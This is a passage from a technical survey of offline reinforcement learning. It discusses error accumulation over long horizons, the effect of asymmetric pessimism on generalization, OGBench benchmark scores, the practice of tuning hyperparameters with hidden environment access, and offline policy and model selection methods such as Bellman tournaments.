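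They tested IQL, a contrastive method, flow-based imitation and SAC+BC, which has a cloning penalty like that of TD3+BC. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with the eight cubes. Success rates often leveled off far below 100% as the data grew. A network with 591 million parameters, about 35 times the usual size, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

Park and colleagues suspected that errors accumulate over long chains of bootstrapping. They tested this with a "combination lock" of up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered all states and actions evenly, so pessimism was unnecessary. They compared two versions of deep Q-learning, one that bootstrapped after every step and one that bootstrapped after every 64 steps. Both fitted their own labels about equally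 well, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its Q-values, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. The one-step version's errors were largest in the states farthest from the end.

The identity from the first section predicts this growth, since the error in a predicted return is the sum of the Bellman errors along the trajectory. Without discounting, an error of 0.01 in the same direction at each of 4,096 steps adds up to 41. With 64-step labels there are only 64 updates, so the same error per update adds up to 0.64.

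The same theory is less able to explain why the scores level off. In a typical bound, going from a million to a billion transitions divides the statistical error by about 32. If performance stops improving anyway, the remaining error probably comes from the function class or the optimization. The theorems exclude both by assuming completeness and exact regression. Park and colleagues can't rule out that some untested setting would make one-step learning work, but larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all on the lock.

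Shortening the horizon worked better. With the same network size, SAC+BC did much better with multi-step labels than with one-step labels on several of the four large tasks. Splitting the policy into one part that picks subgoals and another that reaches them helped on other tasks, including the cubes. The paper's method, SHARSA, combines multi-step labels with a split policy. It samples several subgoals from an imitation model, picks the one with the highest value and uses a second imitation model to reach it. Only SHARSA and a close variant achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks, and neither mastered all of them.

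### Uneven pessimism

Most theorems in earlier sections bound the amount of pessimism along a comparison policy. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, show that the pattern of pessimism can matter more than the amount when a policy is tested on new versions of a task. In their example, a two-jointed arm must move its hand to the center of a circle. The shoulder is fixed at one of four points on the circle during training, but can be anywhere on the circle in the test. The correct movement, seen from the shoulder, is always the same.

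Pessimism can hide this symmetry. If the data contain a movement 10,000 times at one shoulder position and 100 times at another, the count-based bonus that pessimism subtracts is ten times larger at the second position. A network that fits the resulting values learns that the position matters, and may choose the wrong action at positions in between. Subtracting a constant, such as 10, from every value at every position would not change the ranking of the actions.

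Their first theorem applies to infinitely wide networks that learn to copy a given set of pessimistic Q-values. If these values are the same for all training states that the symmetry treats as equivalent, and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, then the network's policy is optimal in the new versions with high probability, however large the underestimation. The second theorem shows that on some problems mild but asymmetric pessimism makes failure certain, although much stronger symmetric pessimism would succeed.

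They tested this on the arm with networks of ordinary size and 50 random seeds. These are average returns at new shoulder positions, where the best possible return is about 1:

| Largest underestimate | Symmetric values | Asymmetric values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The last asymmetric result overstates the problem with generalization, because those networks also scored only 0.51 at the training positions.

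In a real dataset, the behavior policy determines where the pessimism applies. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained IQL on data from a single shoulder position and tried to restore the symmetry. On mixed-quality data, IQL scored 0.34 at new positions. Adding rotated copies of the observations to the policy's training data raised the score to 0.68. Penalizing the policy for producing different outputs for an observation and its rotated copy raised it to 0.96. CQL gave similar results. The remedy requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and they tested it only on this arm.

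Ordinary coverage-based bounds are vacuous here, because a shoulder position missing from the data makes the coverage coefficient infinite whether or not the network generalizes to it.

### From D4RL to OGBench

D4RL, the source of most scores in this report, is no longer demanding enough. In their 2024 study of bottlenecks, Park and colleagues described its locomotion tasks as relatively simple and saturated. Many newer papers use OGBench (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which has 8 types of environment and 85 datasets. It tests whether agents can join pieces of different trajectories, plan over long horizons and cope with random outcomes.

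OGBench was designed for agents that can reach any goal on request. To compare ordinary reward-maximizing methods, researchers fix one goal and relabel the data with rewards for it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes the usual set of 10 environments with five goals each, for a total of 50 tasks.

Hao and colleagues published results for these 50 tasks along with their method VRQL. FQL uses a flow-based policy, and Q-Flow is another method that uses values to guide a generative policy. The scores are average success rates in percent, except for D4RL AntMaze, where they are normalized returns. The first row is the average over all ten groups, and the next five rows are groups this report has not yet covered.

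| Tasks | IQL | FQL | Q-Flow | DriftQL | VRQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 OGBench tasks | 23 | 44 | 54 | 54 | 66 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33 | 58 | 83 | 62 | 88 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Moving one cube | 83 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 99 |
| Scene with several objects | 28 | 56 | 60 | 74 | 75 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 7 | 17 | 30 | 27 | 32 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 57 | 84 | 59 | 84 | 90 |

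The newer methods score far higher than IQL, but the large humanoid maze remains almost unsolved. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. Q-Flow matches DriftQL across OGBench but scores 25 points lower on D4RL AntMaze.

The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, so some of the gaps may be due to differences in code, dataset versions or tuning. For example, IQL's average on D4RL AntMaze is 57 here but was 63 in the original experiments.

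### Tuning with hidden access to the environment

Many of the scores in earlier sections, including those for BRAC, ATAC and NEUBAY, come from settings that the researchers chose by running policies in the real environment. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that this practice is widespread and rarely documented. The amount of tuning differs between papers, so a higher score may reflect more trials rather than a better algorithm.

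Their protocol accounts for the test episodes that tuning requires. Each method gets one fixed range of settings for all datasets. They train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from this range and record each policy's returns over many test episodes. They then simulate a user who has eight of these policies and can run only a limited number of episodes. The user chooses a policy for each episode by an upper confidence bound, which favors policies that have done well so far or have rarely been tried. The method's score is the true average return of the policy that looks best after the last episode.

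In a comparison of ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, none did well on every dataset. ReBRAC came first at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Outside locomotion, three model-based methods, including MOPO and MOReL, never ranked above sixth and failed to beat plain imitation.

More test episodes sometimes led to a worse choice of policy at first. On medium-quality data from the hopping robot, some ReBRAC policies had a mediocre average but occasionally scored higher in an episode than the reliably good policies ever did. Suppose a reliable policy always scores 60, and an erratic one scores 100 with probability 0.3 and 30 otherwise, for an average of 51. After one episode each, the erratic policy has the higher score 30% of the time. With four such erratic policies among the candidates, at least one outscores the reliable policy 76% of the time.

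Jackson and colleagues also put most components of these methods into a single program, but left out CQL because its performance did not justify its complexity. They used the program to replace ReBRAC's cloning term with IQL's weighted imitation. At every budget, the combination beat ReBRAC on six of the nine datasets and IQL on seven. This fits the finding that weighted imitation alone is a weak way to extract a policy, because the combination still follows the gradient of the Q-function.

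### Choosing settings from the data alone

In supervised learning, one can choose between models by their error on held-out examples. Jiang and Xie point out that this works because the error is a simple average. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 held-out examples are enough to estimate a classifier's error rate to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. Offline reinforcement learning has no such test, because the held-out data record what happened under the behavior policy, not under the candidate policy.

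Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that choosing the best of several policies is, in the worst case, as hard as estimating a policy's return. One can estimate the return of $\pi$ by adding an initial choice between a known reward $r$ and following $\pi$. A reliable selection method then shows whether the return is above or below $r$. If $r$ is chosen so that each selection halves the range of possible returns, seven selections locate a return between 0 and 100 to within 1. With $|\mathcal A|$ actions and $H$ steps, selection can therefore need on the order of $|\mathcal A|^{H-1}/\epsilon^2$ episodes. For two actions and 31 steps, this is more than a billion.

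Choosing among trained policies using offline data is also difficult in practice. Liu and colleagues trained CQL policies for two Atari games with different penalty weights and training times, then tried to pick the best from held-out data. They tested fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates each policy's value by repeated regression, and their own method, which trains a network to predict each candidate's Bellman error and picks the one with the smallest. Neither consistently beat a random choice. Their method's guarantee requires that the data cover all candidates and an optimal policy, and that some candidate has a small Bellman error. They suspect that the second condition failed among the less trained policies.

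Fitted Q-evaluation has settings of its own, such as the network size and the learning rate. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, address this part of the problem. Given candidate Q-functions $Q_1,\dots,Q_K$ for one fixed policy $\pi$, their method compares each candidate with every other on held-out transitions. With $h=Q_i-Q_j$, the score of $Q_i$ against $Q_j$ is

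$$\Big|\frac1n\sum h(s,a)\big(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',\pi)\big)\Big|-\frac14\Big|\frac1n\sum h(s,a)\big(h(s,a)-\gamma h(s',\pi)\big)\Big| .$$

The method picks the candidate with the lowest maximum score. If $Q_j$ is the true Q-function, $h$ is exactly the error of $Q_i$, so the first term checks for Bellman errors where $Q_i$ is wrong. The second term limits the influence of bad choices of $Q_j$. As in PRO-RL, the first average has no squared terms, so random next states don't bias it.

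In the previous section's example of the double-sampling problem, a wrong function had a lower squared loss than the true one. In a tournament between the two, the true function wins because its score is lower, 0 against 0.0375.

For independent transitions, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the selected function $\hat Q$ satisfies

$$\|\hat Q-Q^\pi\|\ \le\ \|Q_\star-Q^\pi\|+\frac2\kappa\,\|Q_\star-\mathcal T^\pi Q_\star\|+\frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log(12K/\delta)}{n}},$$

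where $Q_\star$ is the best candidate, the norms are root-mean-square averages over the data distribution and $C$ is a constant. No candidate has to be correct, and the theorem doesn't require Bellman completeness. It does require a number $\kappa>0$ with

$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[h(s,a)\big(h(s,a)-\gamma h(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|\ \ge\ \kappa\,\mathbb E\big[h(s,a)^2\big]$$

for every difference $h$ between $Q_\star$ and another candidate, and for $Q_\star$ itself.

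If $\pi$ collected the data, $\kappa=1-\gamma$ works. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $2/\kappa$ is then 200, so if the best candidate has a Bellman error of 0.1, the bound allows an error of 20. With data from another policy, there may be no such $\kappa$. One is guaranteed to exist if following $\pi$ for one step from the data makes no state-action pair more than 1.02 times as common as it is in the data. A weighted version of the method avoids the requirement, but it has to estimate how often $\pi$ visits each pair.

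On a benchmark with the hopping robot, the unweighted method's choices gave an average error of 1.8 in the estimated return, compared with 2.5 for the better version of an earlier tournament method and 6.8 for the squared loss. Van der Laan and colleagues also tested the unweighted method on 220 combinations of robots, datasets and target policies, mostly built from D4RL data. The average error was 60% of the gap between the best and worst reference policies, which is too large to rank policies reliably. The earlier tournament method did about as well.
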